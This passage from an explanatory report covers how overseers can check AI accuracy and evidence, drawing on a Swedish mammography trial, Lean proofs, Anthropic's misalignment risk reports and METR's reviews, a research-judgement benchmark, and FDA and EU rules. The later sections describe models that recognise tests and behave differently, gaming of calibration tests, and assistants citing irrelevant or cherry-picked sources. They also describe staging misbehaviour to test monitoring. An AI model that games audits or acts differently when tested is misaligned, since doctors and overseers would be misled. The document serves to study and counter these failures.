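A large hospital could collect a few hundred outcomes for common questions in weeks. For a question about five-year survival, it would have to wait five years, and by then the developer would have replaced the model several times.

Overseers can't observe some of the outcomes they need to check an assistant's accuracy. Suppose doctors prescribe a drug only when the assistant gives it at least a 67% chance of helping. The hospital then learns what happened to patients who received the drug, but not whether it would have helped the others. The assistant could be far too pessimistic about those others, and the audit would not detect it. A trial that assigned the drug at random would provide the missing outcomes, but a hospital can't run one for every question.

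An auditor can instead use questions with known answers, such as exam questions. But a model that is well calibrated on medical exams may be overconfident in harder settings, as *BAS* reported, so good results may not carry over to real patients. The auditor needs a reason to think the test questions resemble the real ones, and the test results can't provide it.

### Mammograms and proofs

Overseers already accept some uses of AI, for very different reasons. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women, software gave each mammogram a risk score. With the software's help, one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image without AI.

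The researchers judged the software by outcomes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so Gommers and colleagues also counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, and published the results in The Lancet in January 2026. Screening had caught 80.5% of all the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, and 98.5% of healthy women in both groups got a correct negative result.

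Even this trial was too small to answer every question. Cancers between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference could have been due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Testing the software required tens of thousands of women and years of follow-up, though it didn't require knowing why the software gave a particular image a high score. The results are also specific to this software, these radiologists and Swedish women.

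Mathematicians accept an AI's proof once its steps have been checked. In 2026 AI systems proved several famous conjectures, and developers wrote many of the proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Suppose a system produces 1,000 attempted proofs and only 10 are valid. The checker rejects the other 990, and mathematicians can rely on the 10 regardless of the system's 99% failure rate or any confidence figure it gave.

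When Lean verifies a proof, the best possible evidence also establishes the truth, so overseers don't have to choose between evidence quality and predictive accuracy. But people still have to check that the formal statement in Lean means the same as the conjecture, because Lean would also accept a flawless proof of a slightly different statement.

Most other tasks offer the overseer less than either of these:

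| Task | Can someone check each answer? | Can someone count outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem in Lean | Yes, apart from the meaning of the statement | There is little need to |
| Writing software | Partly, with tests | Yes, as faults appear in use |
| Reading mammograms | Partly, because a biopsy can confirm a cancer but missed cancers appear later | Yes, in a large trial |
| Recommending a drug | Partly, by reading the trials | Slowly, and only for patients who take it |
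| Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe | Partly, by examining the argument | No |

In the last row, the overseer has almost nothing to rely on except evidence and reasoning.

### Estimating risk from AI itself

Anthropic publishes reports on whether its own models could cause a catastrophe. Part of its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic states its conclusions in likelihood words, calling it "very unlikely" that severe misalignment affects a model's behaviour everywhere without anyone having noticed. It bases this judgment on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests.

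Counting outcomes can't show whether "very unlikely" is calibrated, because we would expect to see no catastrophe whether the risk was 0.1% or 10%. So an overseer has to examine the four grounds. Anthropic itself lists some weaknesses, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. That would undermine the alignment tests and perhaps also the experience with earlier models. Since one flaw could affect both, the four grounds together may be weaker evidence than four independent ones.

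METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

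An overseer who heard only "low risk" would miss the most useful information, which is why the risk is low. Limited capabilities stop being a reason when a more capable model arrives, while good safeguards might protect against that model too. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

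METR (2026) reached a similar verdict in March, agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. METR would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are limited evidence about outcomes. Ten weeks without a major incident, taken alone, would rule out only a weekly chance of one above about 26%. They are better evidence against frequent small failures.

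In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the wording, and cited its own earlier finding that such surveys rarely get calibrated answers. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

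These reviews were useful even though METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion each time, because a correct conclusion reached on poor grounds is no guide to whether the next one will be correct. By November, the conclusion was less reassuring. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

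#### Who gets to see the evidence

When overseers ask for evidence, someone must decide who may see it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to safety is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The company has therefore begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, so that evaluators can study the evidence and publish their conclusions.

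In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their conclusions. Outside scientists would then have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wouldn't have to trust their judgment calls. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful investigation from a friendly one. Publishing evidence also lets other companies copy safety methods that work, and brings in scientists who don't profit from faster development.

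Evaluators of catastrophic risk have no track record, for the same reason that the company has none, so overseers cannot judge them by past accuracy as they would a forecaster. Cotra's case is therefore stronger for catastrophic risk than it would be for mammography, where a regulator could publish the error rates and keep the software secret.

Her standard is hard to meet. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see how much they are taking on trust. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.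 A second reader would be especially valuable for evidence like that.

### Judging research without outcomes

Overseers may want AI to help with this work by judging which safety research is worth doing. A proposal's value might become clear only years later, if anyone carries it out at all. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore measured models against the opinions of experienced researchers.

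Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals. Four researchers scored each set from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. They also reported their confidence. Before the discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed an estimated 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After it, agreement rose to 68% among preferences they held with strong confidence. The team then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and raised estimated agreement to 77%.

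The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so it may have done little better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the best models on tests of practical tasks. Almost all the models tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. Models can evidently succeed at tasks with checkable answers without sharing these researchers' judgment.

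The researchers' stated confidence predicted agreement with their colleagues, which is not the same as predicting which research will succeed. Researchers who share a mistaken assumption will agree confidently. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* also doubted that the judges had the resources to form a considered opinion. The score measures how closely a model follows expert opinion, and an overseer who uses it to measure accuracy is assuming that the experts are right.

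The models also gave a probability that each proposal was the better one, but the researchers used it only to see which proposal the model preferred. Ninety-two pairs would in any case be too few to check calibration, since checking a single confidence level can take 246. A funder could get real outcomes by funding a random sample of both high-scoring and low-scoring proposals and comparing the results. That would be slow and expensive, but cheaper than letting an AI with poor judgment direct a whole research program.

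### What the rules require

US rules for medical software come close to offering developers a choice between the two targets. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software qualifies only if it meets four criteria:

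- It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The last wording comes from Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm.

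Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software that meets all four criteria is exempt from device regulation. The FDA regulates the rest as devices. Mammography software analyses images, so it can't be exempt. When the FDA reviews this kind of software, it typically looks at measured performance, such as the share of cancers it finds. An assistant that recommends drugs to doctors and shows the trials behind each recommendation might be exempt, in which case the FDA would not measure how often it is right.

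This division makes some sense. A doctor can read a trial, but can't check a risk score computed from an image by looking at the pixels. The weakness is that the exemption depends on what the software is meant to let doctors do, not on what they do. In one of the experiments on citations, most people never opened a source. They were not doctors treating patients, but doctors have less time to check sources. The FDA takes some account of this. According to the National Law Review, it will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a professional can really review the basis for a recommendation.

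A language model can also attach a citation after producing its recommendation, in which case the cited trial is not the basis for the recommendation. The doctor can then review the trial without reviewing what produced the recommendation. A developer could meet the FDA's concern more convincingly by also changing the cited trial and testing whether the recommendation changes.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires both kinds of information for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. A provider must meet both requirements, so showing a system's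 sources doesn't exempt it from measuring accuracy.

But the Act doesn't specify which accuracy metric to use. A provider could truthfully declare that its system is right 90% of the time even if the system states 99% confidence in every prediction. An accuracy figure also depends on the test cases, so a bank whose customers differ from those cases would have to measure accuracy again.

### What developers ask of their models

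Overseers can also compare a model's behaviour with its developer's instructions. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be calibrated and to follow the evidence, without ranking the two. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on outcomes. It tells the model to express uncertainty and ranks five results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a "hedged right answer", no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

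The Brier score produces the same order. If "confident" means 95% and "hedged" means 60%, and giving no answer counts as 50%, the penalties are:

| Result | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.0025 |
| Hedged and right | 0.16 |
| No answer | 0.25 |
| Hedged and wrong | 0.36 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.90 |

The ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge, because that depends on the size of the gaps between ranks. If a confident error were only slightly worse than a hedged one, the model would do best by sounding confident most of the time. The ranking also doesn't depend on evidence, so a lucky guess stated with confidence gets the top rank.

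Neither document gives a pass mark that an auditor could use, such as a maximum calibration error or a minimum share of supported citations. Both describe what the developers want, and somebody else has to turn that into a test.

### Gaming either target

Once a hospital or a regulator sets a test, developers have a reason to aim for a good score instead of the quality the test is meant to measure. A developer can game a calibration test by adding easy questions. Suppose an assistant states 90% confidence in its answers to 100 hard questions and gets 60 right. The developer adds 300 easy questions, on which the assistant also states 90% and is always right. It is now right on 360 of 400 questions, which matches its stated 90%. An auditor who chooses the questions, or checks hard and easy ones separately, will catch this.

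Vague answers are harder for an auditor to catch. "This drug may help some patients" is almost always true, so an assistant can state 99% confidence in it and be well calibrated, even though a doctor learns nothing from it. The auditor would have to score how specific an answer is as well as whether it is right.

A developer can also train a model on questions like those in the test. Cotra makes this complaint about the alignment benchmarks that AI companies publish, since it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. A model that recognizes a test could also behave differently during it, even if nobody intended it to. METR's March review warned that awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment.

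Evidence is at least as easy to fake. An assistant can cite a famous trial that doesn't support its claim, or keep searching until it finds a favourable study. It can add irrelevant links, which users in *Search Arena* rewarded almost as much as supporting ones. It can also rate nearly all its evidence as weak to avoid blame for mistakes. Intelligence analysts who choose "moderate" confidence for most of their reports get some of the same protection.

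An auditor can catch citations that don't support an assistant's claims by checking a random sample. If 2% of the citations have this fault, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Selective searching needs a different test, in which the auditor gives the assistant a collection of mostly unfavourable trials and sees whether it cites only the favourable ones.

Using both targets makes cheating harder, because faking one tends to create a detectable mismatch with the other. If a developer trains an assistant to call most of its evidence "high certainty", an auditor can check whether those answers are right more often than the low-certainty ones. If they aren't, the grades are suspect. This wouldn't prove cheating, though, since honest Cochrane reviewers' grades were also poor at predicting which results would last. An assistant with an excellent record but irrelevant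 citations may have seen the test questions in training, which the auditor can check by asking about events that happened after the training ended.

This reply is limited because each check needs its own independent material. Suppose the auditor takes the "right" answers from the same published reviews the assistant cites. If journals have left out the unfavourable trials, the assistant will wrongly appear both accurate and well evidenced. Outcomes from the hospital's own patients could reveal the error, but only with a suitable comparison group.

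For catastrophic risk, the auditor has no outcomes to compare with the evidence, so she can't check one target against the other. She can still test parts of the argument that do have outcomes. For example, if Anthropic says its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, evaluators can stage 300 attempts at misbehaviour and count how many the monitoring misses. If it catches all 300, they can conclude that it misses fewer than about 1% of attempts like those. They still wouldn't know whether a capable model would try something they hadn't thought of.
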